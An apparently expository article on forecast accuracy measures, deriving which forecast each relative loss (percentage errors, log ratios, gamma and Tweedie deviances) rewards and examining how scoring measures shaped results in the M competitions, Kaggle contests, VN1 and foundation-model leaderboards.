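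Tichy and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping forecasts with similar predicted sales and comparing each group's score with the best possible score for that selling rate. They group by predicted rather than actual sales because selecting high-sales days afterwards would make even an unbiased forecast look too low. They also grade forecasts that fall short of the ideal from "excellent" to "unacceptable", with thresholds that each industry can adjust.

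The Poisson limit is an approximation because it assumes that each customer buys at most one unit. This roughly holds at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, where about 87.5% of items sell singly. Bathroom tiles in a hardware shop sell in one large batch or not at all, so their unavoidable error is far higher than the Poisson distribution implies.

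## Relative losses that do not pull forecasts down

Scaled errors treat a miss of 10 units the same in a month with 20 sales as in a month with 200. Some users may prefer to measure errors in proportion to sales, as MAPE does, but MAPE usually pulls forecasts below the median. Several other losses compare the forecast x with the actual y in relative terms. The table gives the best forecast under each of them, first as a general rule and then for a lognormal outcome, the bakery's orders (mean 38, median 20) and the gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1 (mean 2, median 1.68).

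| Loss | Best forecast | Lognormal | Bakery | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared percentage error | E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²] | exp(μ − 1.5σ²) | 13.4 | 0 |
| Error divided by the forecast | Median after weighting by y | exp(μ + σ²) | 100 | 2.67 |
| Absolute log ratio | Median | exp(μ) | 20 | 1.68 |
| Squared log ratio | Geometric mean | exp(μ) | 26.7 | 1.53 |
| Product of relative errors | √(E[Y] / E[1/Y]) | exp(μ) | 27.4 | 1.41 |
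| Gamma deviance | Mean | exp(μ + σ²/2) | 38 | 2 |

For a lognormal distribution, the losses in the first two rows give neither the median nor the mean. Of the losses in the table, only the absolute log ratio always gives the median and only the gamma deviance always gives the mean.

### Squared percentage error

Squaring the percentage error gives the penalty (x − y)²/y². Its expected value is

x² E[1/Y²] − 2x E[1/Y] + 1

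This is a quadratic in x with its lowest point at E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²], a result that Gneiting credits to Park and Stefanski (1998).

The weight on each outcome is now 1/y² instead of MAPE's 1/y, so small outcomes count for even more. For a lognormal, this weight moves the centre of the logarithms from μ to μ − 2σ², and taking the mean instead of the median adds back σ²/2. The best forecast is therefore exp(μ − 1.5σ²), which is lower than MAPE's exp(μ − σ²). With a median of 100 and σ = 1, the best forecast is 22.3, compared with 36.8 under MAPE.

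The bakery's best forecast rises from 10 to 13.4 orders because a mean, unlike a median, depends on the size of the rare large outcome. For the gamma distribution, E[1/Y²] is infinite, so every positive forecast has an infinite expected loss and the best forecast is zero.

### Dividing by the forecast

Dividing the absolute error by the forecast x instead of the actual y tends to pull forecasts up. The penalty is |x − y| / x, and the best forecast is the median after multiplying each outcome's probability p by y. For the bakery, the weights p × y are 3, 5, 10 and 20. The largest outcome, 100 orders, has more than half of the total weight, so it is the best forecast even though it has only a one-in-five chance of occurring.

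When the absolute error is divided by the forecast, the best forecast for a lognormal with a median of 100 and σ = 1 is 272, well above the mean of 165. Squaring this relative error raises the best forecast further, to E[Y²] / E[Y], which is 448 for the same lognormal.

In Gneiting's simulation, an asset's value averages 1 over time. When error is measured relative to the forecast, an optimist who always forecasts 5 ranks ahead of a statistician who knows the true expected value every day, with a mean error of 0.87 against 0.97.

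Financial researchers use this loss to judge forecasts of volatility, the variance of an asset's returns. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, examines the distortions that common losses cause when judging these forecasts. Patton notes that some researchers in the field use the name MAPE for the error divided by the forecast. A "MAPE" in a volatility paper may therefore reward forecasts that are too high.

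Patton derives the best forecast under nine losses when researchers use a day's squared return to measure that day's variance. With normally distributed returns, these forecasts range from about a quarter of the true variance to three times the true variance. That may be why so many studies in this field found that the best model changed with the loss.

### The log accuracy ratio

Tofallis proposes a measure based on ln(x/y), the logarithm of the ratio of forecast x to actual value y. The logarithm is zero for a perfect forecast. Forecasts of double and half the actual value give 0.69 and −0.69, so squaring gives them equal penalties. In simulations, selecting models by this measure identified the right one far more reliably than selecting by MAPE.

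Since ln(x/y) = ln x − ln y, the squared log ratio is squared error on logarithms. The best choice of ln x is the mean of ln Y, so the best forecast is exp(E[ln Y]), the geometric mean of Y. Tofallis proves this for regression models and considers it an advantage over MAPE, whose best forecast is not a simple statistic.

The geometric mean equals the median when the logarithms are symmetrically distributed, as they are for a lognormal. Otherwise it can be above the median, as for the bakery, or below it, as for the gamma distribution. For Gneiting's asset, the geometric mean is 28% of the expected value and the median is 45.5%.

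Gneiting gives the general rule that any loss of the form |g(x) − g(y)|, where x is the forecast and y is the actual value, elicits the median if g is an increasing function. The logarithm is increasing, so the absolute log ratio, |ln(x/y)|, elicits the median even though it depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual.

Few managers think in logarithms, but an analyst can convert the result back into a percentage. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reviews the use of MAPE in models of the Earth's radiation belts. It recommends the median log ratio for measuring bias. Its accuracy measure, the "median symmetric accuracy", converts the median absolute log ratio into a percentage, so a value of 0.18 becomes about 20%.

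Many forecasters minimise the squared log ratio unintentionally, because they fit a model to the logarithm of sales by squared error and then convert its forecasts back. *Honey, I Shrunk the Target Variable*, a blog post by the IT company inovex, shows the effect on a database of used cars. A model that predicts one price for every car gives the mean, €6,704, when fitted to the prices by squared error. When fitted to the logarithms and converted back, it gives €4,064, which is close to the median. If the prices were exactly lognormal, a gap of this size would mean that σ is about 1.

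If a model's errors are normally distributed on the log scale, a forecaster who wants the mean can multiply the converted forecast by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of those errors. Including a car's age and mileage in the model reduces the errors, so the correction is smaller.

Sales models routinely use logarithmic or square-root transformations, and both lead to systematic under-forecasting if the bias is not corrected, according to *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022). Two methods of correcting the bias improved the models' performance by up to 50%.

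The logarithm of zero is undefined, so all versions of the log ratio need positive actuals and forecasts. Adding 1 to both avoids the problem, but then the best forecast depends on the unit of measurement again.

### Multiplying the two relative errors

An error divided by the actual favours low forecasts, and an error divided by the forecast favours high ones, so a combination might balance. Statisticians first tried adding the two. The sum has a sharp corner at x = y, which complicates both the fitting and the calculation of standard errors. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Least Product Relative Error Estimation*, multiply them instead:

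(x − y)² / (xy) = x/y + y/x − 2

This loss is smooth, and its expected value is x E[1/Y] + E[Y]/x − 2. The first term rises with x and the second falls, and their sum is lowest where they are equal, at x = √(E[Y] / E[1/Y]). This is the geometric mean of the ordinary mean E[Y] and the harmonic mean 1/E[1/Y]. For the bakery it is √(38 × 19.7) = 27.4 orders. For a lognormal, the mean is above the median by the factor exp(σ²/2) and the harmonic mean is below the median by the same factor, so the best forecast is the median.

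For moderate errors, the product nearly equals the squared log ratio. A forecast 20% too high has a loss of 0.033 under both. A forecast ten times too high has a loss of 8.1 under the product and 5.3 under the squared log ratio, so the product penalises extreme errors more heavily.

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the method by simulating 200 observations 1,000 times. When the logarithms of the errors were spread evenly between −2 and 2, minimising the product of the two relative errors gave considerably better estimates than minimising their sum, or minimising squared or absolute error on logarithms. With lognormal errors, it did only about as well as squared error on logarithms. They also fitted a model to 200 men and used it to predict the body fat of 51 others. The product did best on all four error measures, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one split of a small data set.

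The theory requires the random factor in each observation to have the same mean as its reciprocal. A lognormal factor with median 1 meets this condition, but the factor in real sales may not. The loss also requires E[1/Y] to be finite, which can fail when values are at or near zero. Chen, Lin and colleagues had to remove one man from their data whose body fat was recorded as 0%, presumably in error. In sales data, a month recorded as zero is usually correct.

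### The gamma deviance

The gamma deviance comes from regression models for positive, skewed quantities such as insurance claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, a guide for actuaries, writes it as

2 × [(y − x)/x − ln(y/x)]

The factor of 2 and the terms that don't contain x have no effect on which forecast is best. Removing them leaves

y/x + ln x

Economists know this version as QLIKE and regularly use it to evaluate variance forecasts, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026).

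The expected loss of a forecast x is E[Y]/x + ln x, which depends on the distribution of Y only through its mean. The slope, (x − E[Y])/x², is negative below the mean and positive above it, so the mean is the only minimum. For the bakery, the expected loss is 4.64 at the mean of 38, 4.90 at 20 and 6.10 at 10.

The gamma deviance avoids MAPE's bias because it weights all outcomes equally. When the forecast x rises by a small step d, the loss on an outcome y changes by d(x − y)/x², compared with 2d(x − y) under squared error. Dividing by x² scales the change by the same factor for every outcome, so the changes still sum to zero when x is the mean. Squared percentage error divides by y² instead, which gives small outcomes more weight.

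A change of unit multiplies x and y by the same number. This does not change y/x and adds the same constant to every forecast's loss, so the ranking of forecasts stays the same. Wüthrich treats an unchanged ranking as a requirement, since an insurer should not choose a different model because it keeps its accounts in dollars instead of euros.

The loss also works when the actual is zero, in which case it equals ln x. For a product that sells nothing in 90% of periods, the best forecast is still the mean, whereas symmetric MAPE is minimised by a forecast of zero. Zero actuals require the short formula, because the full deviance contains ln y and is infinite when y is zero.

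Near-zero actuals don't distort the ranking of Gneiting's three forecasters under the gamma deviance either. The statistician has the lowest expected loss, at least 0.8 below the optimist's and at least 16 below the pessimist's.

### All the losses that elicit the mean

Gneiting sets out a result by Savage (1971) that describes every loss that elicits the mean. Under mild conditions, it must have the form

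φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a strictly convex function, one whose graph always curves upwards. Statisticians call these losses Bregman functions.

On a plot of φ with the tangent drawn at the forecast x, the loss is the height of the curve above the tangent at the actual y. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss is E[φ(Y)] minus the tangent's height at the mean of Y. The tangent is never above the curve, so its height at the mean is greatest when it touches the curve there. The average loss is therefore smallest when x is the mean.

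With φ(x) = x² the formula gives squared error, and with φ(x) = −ln x it gives y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which is half the gamma deviance. Patton proves that, ignoring constant factors and terms without x, squared error is the only loss in the class that depends on the difference between forecast and actual alone, and the gamma deviance is the only one that depends on their ratio alone. A user who wants the penalty to depend only on proportional error, and the best forecast to be the mean, therefore has one choice, the gamma deviance.

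A user who can relax the first condition has more choice. Wüthrich describes a family of losses with φ″(x) = x^(−p). Each is minimised in expectation by forecasting the mean, and each ranks forecasts the same way in any unit. The value of p controls how much large products count. The last column compares the loss from a forecast that is 10% too high for a product that sells 1,000 units with the loss from the same percentage error for one that sells 10.

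| p | Loss | Cost at 1,000 units relative to 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | 10,000 times as high |
| 1 | Poisson deviance | 100 times as high |
| 2 | Gamma deviance | The same |
| 3 | Inverse Gaussian deviance | One-hundredth |

The Poisson deviance, y ln(y/x) − y + x without its factor of 2, seems a sensible compromise for a retailer that wants its largest products to count for more than the rest but not to dominate the loss.

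Most of these losses are also deviances of Tweedie distributions, a family that includes the normal, Poisson and gamma. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, show that these deviances equal twice the corresponding functions in Gneiting's paper. For p between 1 and 2, the Tweedie distribution has a positive probability of exactly zero and a continuous spread of positive values. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) proposes it for rainfall, which is zero on many days and occasionally very heavy. Demand for slow-moving products has a similar distribution.

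### Where the gamma deviance falls short

Two losses that are both minimised in expectation by forecasting the mean can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. Patton compared two forecasts of the daily variance of IBM's share price over 2,500 days: a 60-day average and RiskMetrics, a method that gives recent days more weight. RiskMetrics did better on QLIKE and the 60-day average on squared error, though only the QLIKE difference was statistically significant. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two such losses can give completely contradictory rankings.

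The gamma deviance is also far from symmetric, yet the forecast that minimises its expected value is exactly the mean. For an actual of 100, a forecast of 50 gives a loss more than four times as large as a forecast of 150 (0.307 against 0.072, without the factor of 2).

Gamma deviance values are hard to explain to anyone outside statistics. In Wüthrich's simulated insurance example, charging every customer the same average premium gives a deviance of 0.3193. A scheme that varies premiums by customer, corrected for its pricing errors, gives 0.3178. Most of the loss comes from unavoidable randomness in the claims, but a manager comparing the two numbers would probably conclude that the scheme was worthless. For small errors, the square root of the full deviance is close to the percentage error. For example, it is 9.4% for a 10% over-forecast. This conversion may help in a meeting, but it fails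 for large errors.

The loss y/x + ln x, for sales y and forecast x, requires positive forecasts. If a product sells, a forecast close to zero gives a very large loss because of the y/x term. If the product sells nothing in the whole test period, its average loss falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero, so one such product can dominate an average over thousands of products.

Removing the bias also does not stop small actuals from dominating the loss. For the shop that sold 100, 80, 120, 90 and 1 units, with every forecast 10 units too high, the last week accounts for 96% of the MAPE. It accounts for 99% of the loss under both the squared log ratio and the gamma deviance, defined so that a perfect forecast scores zero.

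## What forecasting competitions show

In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish the history of many series, hold back the most recent values and score everyone's forecasts of them. The best-known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run with colleagues since 1982. They are useful evidence on error measures because each used a different one, on real data, and because some entrants have described how they built their forecasts. The table lists them with three other contests, including Rossmann and Web Traffic, which ran on Kaggle, a data science competition website.

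| Competition | Series | Main measure | Forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, 1982 | 1,001 | MAPE, among others | Usually below the median |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | sMAPE, among others | Near the median |
| Rossmann, 2015 | 1,115 | Root mean squared percentage error | Usually far below the mean |
| Web Traffic, 2017 | About 145,000 | sMAPE | Near the median, or zero |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | sMAPE and MASE, relative to a benchmark | Near the median |
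| M5, 2020 | 42,840 | Weighted RMSSE | Close to the mean |
| VN1, 2024 | Over 15,000 | Absolute error plus bias, as a share of sales | Above the median for most products |

### From MAPE to sMAPE

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones. Several statisticians did not believe it, and one suggested that the result reflected the analysts' skill. Makridakis and Hibon responded with the M-competition, a larger study that anyone could enter. In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman considers it the first true forecasting competition.

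The first M-competition used 1,001 series from demography, industry and economics, all with positive values. Hyndman finds the lack of zero or negative values curious, because it made MAPE possible to compute but did not reflect real data. The organisers used several accuracy measures, and one of their four main findings was that the ranking of methods varied with the measure.

M3 tripled the number of series, which were again all positive. Its main measure was sMAPE, which Makridakis had proposed to fix MAPE's faults. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that the organisers also reported two measures based on medians, and that both M and M3 counted how often each method beat a benchmark. The most accurate entry was Theta, which later turned out to be equivalent to averaging a straight-line trend and a form of exponential smoothing. The commercial program ForecastPro also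 did very well. The only neural network did relatively poorly. In a follow-up contest on 111 of the monthly series, none of the more than 60 algorithms beat the original M3 entries.

Forecasters still use the M3 data to test software. Hyndman publishes the sMAPE, MAPE and MASE of his R package's forecasts on these data, and would like commercial suppliers to do the same. Reporting several measures lets readers see whether a method's ranking depends on the measure used.

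### M4 and the average of two measures

M4 expanded the data to 100,000 series. The organisers scored each method on both sMAPE and MASE, because both were popular and forecasters had not agreed on a single best measure. They combined the two in the overall weighted average, or OWA:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 is a naive forecast that removes any seasonal pattern it detects, then puts it back. An OWA of 0.9 means the method's errors were on average 10% smaller than Naive2's. Suppose a method has an sMAPE of 7.82% and a MASE of 0.889 on series where Naive2 has 9.22% and 1.092. The two ratios are 0.848 and 0.814, and the OWA is their average, 0.831.

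Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a method that combined exponential smoothing and a neural network. Its OWA was 0.821, against 0.838 for the runner-up. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, Smyl's method was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simple methods. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were also combinations. Pure machine-learning entries did worse than standard statistical methods, as Uber acknowledged in its account of the contest.

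In his commentary on M4, Kolassa objected to the scoring because no single forecast can be best on two measures that have different best forecasts. An entrant with a complete predictive distribution would want to submit one number for the MASE and another for the sMAPE. Kolassa makes the same argument about squared and absolute error in *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*.

The objection that MASE and sMAPE favour different forecasts is correct, but the difference mattered little in practice in M4. The median has the lowest expected MASE, and the best forecast under sMAPE is usually close to the median. The two forecasts can differ greatly when a series contains many zeros, but the organisers had left such series out.

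*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* reports that the M4 organisers added a constant to series with low values, raising the minimum to 10, to avoid problems with percentage errors. This changes sMAPE but not MASE. If the actual is 2 and the forecast is 4, the sMAPE is 66.7%. Adding 10 to both reduces it to 15.4%, although the absolute error is still two units. M4 results therefore provide little evidence about how sMAPE behaves near zero.

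### How the M4 winner trained his network

In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) regarded sMAPE and MASE as similar because both divide an absolute error to make it scale-free. His method already divided each series by its own level and seasonal pattern before passing it to the network, so he reasoned that the training loss could be a plain absolute error.

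Tests on held-back data then showed that the forecasts tended to be too high. Smyl replaced the absolute error with the pinball loss and aimed slightly below the median. The next table gives the percentile he used for each type of series. The last column shows how far this lowers the forecast, calculated for a lognormal outcome with σ = 0.1.

| Series | Percentile | Change from the median |
|---|---|---|
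| Yearly | 50th | 0 |
| Monthly, daily and hourly | 49th | −0.25% |
| Weekly | 47th | −0.75% |
| Quarterly | 45th | −1.25% |

Smyl used these percentiles to correct an error in his own network, not to exploit a measure that favours low forecasts. Neither of M4's measures favours them.

Smyl suspected that training on logarithms caused the upward bias, but this is doubtful. A network that minimised absolute error perfectly on the log scale would still forecast the median, because taking logarithms preserves the order of outcomes. Smyl also averaged forecasts from many training runs, and averaging after converting back from logarithms does push the result up, but only by about 0.1% if the forecasts differed by about 5%. His 95% prediction intervals had the same upward bias, with actual values falling below the lower limit more often than they exceeded the upper one.

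In conference slides from before M4, Smyl (2017) pointed out that neural network software accepts custom losses, so the training loss can match the accuracy measure, for example by training directly for sMAPE. He considers this a great practical advantage of neural networks.

*N-BEATS* (2019) describes a neural network whose developers trained separate copies on sMAPE, MASE and MAPE and then combined the forecasts. The combined forecasts had an OWA of 0.795 on the M4 data, beating Smyl's winning 0.821 by more than Smyl had beaten the runner-up. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the choice of losses, because the network and the number of combined copies also differed. The developers also had the advantage of working after the contest, when the actual values were public.

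Training a model on the measure used to score it is legitimate in a contest, where all entrants know the measure in advance. It can make comparisons unfair in research papers, where one team often trains all the models. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every model by absolute error but train only the new one to minimise it, while the others minimise squared error. The new model may then win because it forecasts the median and the others forecast the mean.

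### Two Kaggle contests with percentage errors

Entrants in the Web Traffic contest forecast daily visits to about 145,000 Wikipedia articles and were scored with sMAPE, although many articles had days with no visits. The winner, Artur Suilin, judged that he could not train a network directly on sMAPE because it gives no direction for improvement when the actual value is zero. He instead trained on a smoothed version with a minimum denominator, which Hewamalage and colleagues later reviewed.

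Suilin also rounded his final forecasts to whole numbers, which suits sMAPE when the data are counts. A website operator adding up forecasts for a thousand rarely viewed articles would have been better off without the rounding.

Entrants in the Rossmann contest forecast daily sales at 1,115 German drugstores. The contest scored the forecasts by root mean squared percentage error and ignored days without sales. Many entrants fitted their models to the logarithm of sales by squared error, which gives the median if sales are lognormal. In that case, the best forecast under squared percentage error is the median multiplied by exp(−1.5σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error in log sales. The best entries had errors of about 10%, so σ was roughly 0.1 and the factor was about 0.985.

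Some entrants multiplied all their forecasts by a constant slightly below one. For lognormal sales with σ = 0.1, the calculated factor reduces the expected error from 10.09% to 9.98%, a relative reduction of about 1%. The scores of leading entries in such contests often differ by less than that. The shops would gain nothing, because the reduced forecasts would be about 2% below average sales every day.

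Noisier sales would have made this adjustment much larger. At σ = 0.5 the factor is 0.69, so an entrant trying to win would have had to submit forecasts far below the sales they expected.

### M5 and the return to squared error

M5 was the first M competition whose data had many zeros. The data were daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in the United States. Entrants forecast sales 28 days ahead, and the organisers scored the forecasts for individual products and for department, store and state totals, which made 42,840 series.

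The organisers rejected absolute errors because these would favour forecasts close to zero, while the aim was to forecast average demand. They chose the RMSSE and weighted each series by its recent sales revenue. Squared error also suits a contest that includes totals, because the mean of a total is the sum of the individual means, which is usually not true of medians. Each RMSSE averages squared errors over 28 days and then takes the square root, so the best forecast may be slightly below the mean.

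The winner, a student named YeonJun In, used LightGBM and was more than 20% more accurate than the best benchmark. His model's loss was based on the Tweedie distribution and, like squared error, favours the mean. The third-placed team also used a Tweedie loss, in a neural network.

These teams trained on a loss that has the same best forecast as the official measure but suits sales data better. Plain squared error gives very large weight to the few products and days with very high sales, so a model that minimises it can learn little from the slow sellers. A Tweedie loss reduces this imbalance and still targets the mean.

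M5 had a second track, in which entrants submitted several quantiles of future sales and the organisers scored them with the pinball loss. This format avoids Kolassa's problem, because the organisers specify which summaries of the distribution entrants should report. In a lecture on its fifth-placed entry, the supply chain software company Lokad starts from the pinball loss and the negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts.

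### A score that adds the bias

The VN1 contest in 2024 tried another way to discourage low forecasts. Its organiser, the consultant Nicolas Vandeput, describes it in Foresight (2025). More than 250 individuals or teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for online retailers, with over 15,000 combinations of product and location. The score was

Score = Σ|x − y| / Σy + |Σ(x − y)| / Σy

The score combines the wMAPE with the size of the total bias as a share of sales. Vandeput uses it with his clients and calls it a good compromise between simplicity and business value.

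At least when there are so many products that total sales are fairly predictable, the best forecasts add up to expected total sales. If they added up to less, raising one of them by a unit would cut the second part of the score by one unit (before dividing by Σy) and increase the expected absolute error by less than one, so the score would improve. If they added up to more, lowering one would improve the score for the same reason. Among forecasts with the right total, the expected absolute error is smallest when every product's forecast is at the same percentile of its distribution.

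The total forecast is then right, but the forecasts for single products are not. Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of product, both lognormal with median 100. One kind is steady, with σ = 0.2 and a mean of 102, and the other is volatile, with σ = 1 and a mean of 165. The best forecasts under the VN1 score are 109 and 157, the 67th percentile of each distribution. The steady forecast is 7% above its mean, which offsets the volatile forecast being 5% below its mean.

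The naive forecast did unusually well in VN1, scoring 50.7% against the winning team's 46.4%. Only about ten entries beat it. One participant tried several models, concluded that the naive forecast was hard to beat, submitted it and came twelfth.

A 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. It included the busy weeks before the new year, so it forecast too much for January to March. Both parts of the score penalise this kind of over-forecast. Vandeput thinks a slightly later test period would probably have removed the naive forecast's advantage. The dates may therefore have affected the ranking as much as the measure did.

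### One model, two forecasts

Kolassa's argument is easiest to see when one model supplies two different point forecasts. *Foundation or Formula?* gives an example using TimesFM-3, a foundation model for time series that Google released in August 2026. Such a model is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series, and it can forecast new ones without further training. TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and its point forecast is the median.

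One of the simulated products sells nothing in about 70% of periods. The researchers scored three forecasts for it, which were the model's median, the average of the model's nine quantiles (which approximates the mean), and a constant forecast of zero. The ranges cover histories of 24 to 200 periods, and the bias is in the same scaled units as the MASE.

| Point forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
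| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Always zero | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 |

The median does better on MASE and the average does better on RMSSE, although both come from the same model and the same predicted distribution of demand. The zero forecast has the lowest MASE of any forecast in the study. A company that chose by MASE would pick it, or something close to it, and keep running out of stock.

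The choice of measure also changes how all the methods rank on this product. The next table gives the results for the methods in the main comparison with a 200-period history.

| Method | MASE | RMSSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.694 | 0.797 | 198.6% |
| AutoETS | 0.939 | 0.706 | 169.2% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 0.706 | 169.3% |
| Combination of three methods | 0.940 | 0.706 | 169.2% |
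| Theta | 0.943 | 0.718 | 170.0% |
| Naive | 1.005 | 0.923 | 86.0% |

AutoETS is an automated version of exponential smoothing. TimesFM-3 is first on MASE, fifth on RMSSE and last on sMAPE. The naive forecast is last on the first two measures and first on sMAPE by a wide margin. It repeats the last value, which is usually zero, so it often gets a perfect score in periods without sales. TimesFM-3 forecasts amounts close to zero but rarely zero itself, so its error in those periods is close to the maximum of 200%. Forecasting zero for every period would give an sMAPE of about 60%, better than any method in the table. The table omits MAPE because it is undefined for all of these series.

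Even with a single measure, the ranking of two forecasts can depend on whether the analyst averages the errors or counts the series on which each forecast is more accurate. On this product, TimesFM-3 has a much lower average MASE than the naive forecast but is slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series. The naive forecast is usually exactly zero, which is slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3's forecast of nearly zero. When the naive forecast is not zero, it repeats a sale for 12 periods and is very inaccurate.

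### How often the ranking changes

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, by Diamantis Koutsandreas and three colleagues, is the largest study of the question, and its results seem to contradict these reversals. It compared the rankings of forecasting methods under the most common measures and found only small discrepancies, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors.

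*Foundation or Formula?* appears to provide a counterexample on ordinary data as well, the seasonal process on which the seasonal naive forecast came first on MAPE, but AutoARIMA came first on MASE for all but the shortest series. The researchers attribute the difference to MAPE's asymmetry. But their MAPE figures are averages over all four series lengths, and the MASE figures are separate for each length. Averaging the MASE over the same lengths gives the following results:

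| Method | MAPE, all lengths | MASE, all lengths | MASE, 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Combination | 4.54% | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| AutoETS | 4.99% | 2.20 | 1.09 |
| Theta | 7.47% | 3.29 | 4.16 |

The first two columns rank the methods identically, and each MAPE is about 2.3 times the corresponding MASE. AutoARIMA is third in both because it failed on the shortest series, where it could not estimate a seasonal pattern from only two years of monthly data. The reordering comes from the series lengths, not from MAPE's asymmetry.

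The same calculation can be done for the other seven processes on which MAPE is defined. In five of them, all six methods have the same order on MAPE and the averaged MASE. In each of the other two, one pair of methods swaps places. One of those swaps affects first place. On that process, which has a drifting level, the combination has the lowest MASE and TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE. The two methods differ by about 1% on MASE and 2% on MAPE, which could easily be due to chance.

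The simulation results match those of Koutsandreas and colleagues wherever the actuals are well above zero. In most of these processes the values stay near 100 and the MAPE is about 2% or 3%. If the outcomes are roughly lognormal, a MAPE of 3% means the MAPE-optimal forecast is only about 0.2% below the mean. The mean, the median and the (−1)-median are then practically the same, so a method that forecasts one well forecasts all of them well.

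The M4 results are similar. *Foundation or Formula?* scored 26 sets of forecasts, including the ten best M4 entries, on 1,000 of the monthly series. The rankings by sMAPE and by MASE have a correlation of 0.93. The two best methods are the same on both measures, and so are the five worst. Ranks differ more in the middle of the table. The seventh-placed M4 entry, by Shaub, is eighth on sMAPE and fifteenth on MASE, and TimesFM-3 is seventh on sMAPE and twelfth on MASE. But the methods there are so close together that an error 2% larger can lower a method by several places. On other M4 series, *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* found a difference of only one place for its network, which came second on MASE and third on OWA for quarterly data.

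Rankings also hide how much the choice of measure matters. If ten methods all forecast the median, two measures can rank them in the same order even when the user needs a different number. The methods in these studies mostly aim at similar summaries of the distribution. The measures would disagree more about a method that deliberately aimed lower, like the Rossmann forecasts multiplied by a constant below one, and the disagreement would grow with the uncertainty.

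The evidence for small differences therefore comes mainly from data on which the measures were unlikely to differ much. The M and M3 series were all positive, and the M4 organisers left out low-volume and intermittent series because zeros cause difficulties. A company that forecasts national monthly totals can expect most measures to rank its methods similarly, but one that forecasts daily sales of slow-moving products in single shops cannot. For the second company, the simulated product with 70% zeros is a better guide than M4.

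### What benchmarks for general-purpose models use

Foundation models have moved much of this competition from one-off contests to permanent leaderboards. *Foundation or Formula?* names two of these leaderboards, GIFT-Eval (2024) and fev-bench (2025), as common benchmarks. GIFT-Eval uses the MASE for point forecasts and the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles, for the whole distribution. Fev-bench relies mainly on a scaled version of the pinball loss and also reports the MASE.

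Both benchmarks divide each model's error on a task by that of the seasonal naive forecast and combine the ratios with a geometric mean, as Davydenko and Fildes recommend. Neither ranks models by MAPE, though MAPE still appears in individual papers and business reports.

The quantile scores in these benchmarks are a better guide than the MASE, because a user can derive whatever number a decision requires from a good distribution, while the MASE favours the median. On the product with 70% zeros, where the median is zero, all five foundation models in *Foundation or Formula?* had MASEs between 0.68 and 0.79, close to that of a zero forecast, and their forecasts were too low by 0.54 to 0.67 in scaled units.

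The choice of data may matter more on these leaderboards than the choice of measure. A 2025 study cited in *Foundation or Formula?* examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models and found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. A 0.1% overlap with the training data could move the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points, which is more than any change of measure does on ordinary positive data.

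A retailer who uses one of these models for slow-moving products should not use the default point forecast. For TimesFM-3, averaging the nine quantiles reduced the bias almost to zero and gave an RMSSE as good as that of the historical average or specialised methods for intermittent demand. It also raised MASE by about a third, so the adjusted forecasts would rank lower on a leaderboard that uses MASE.
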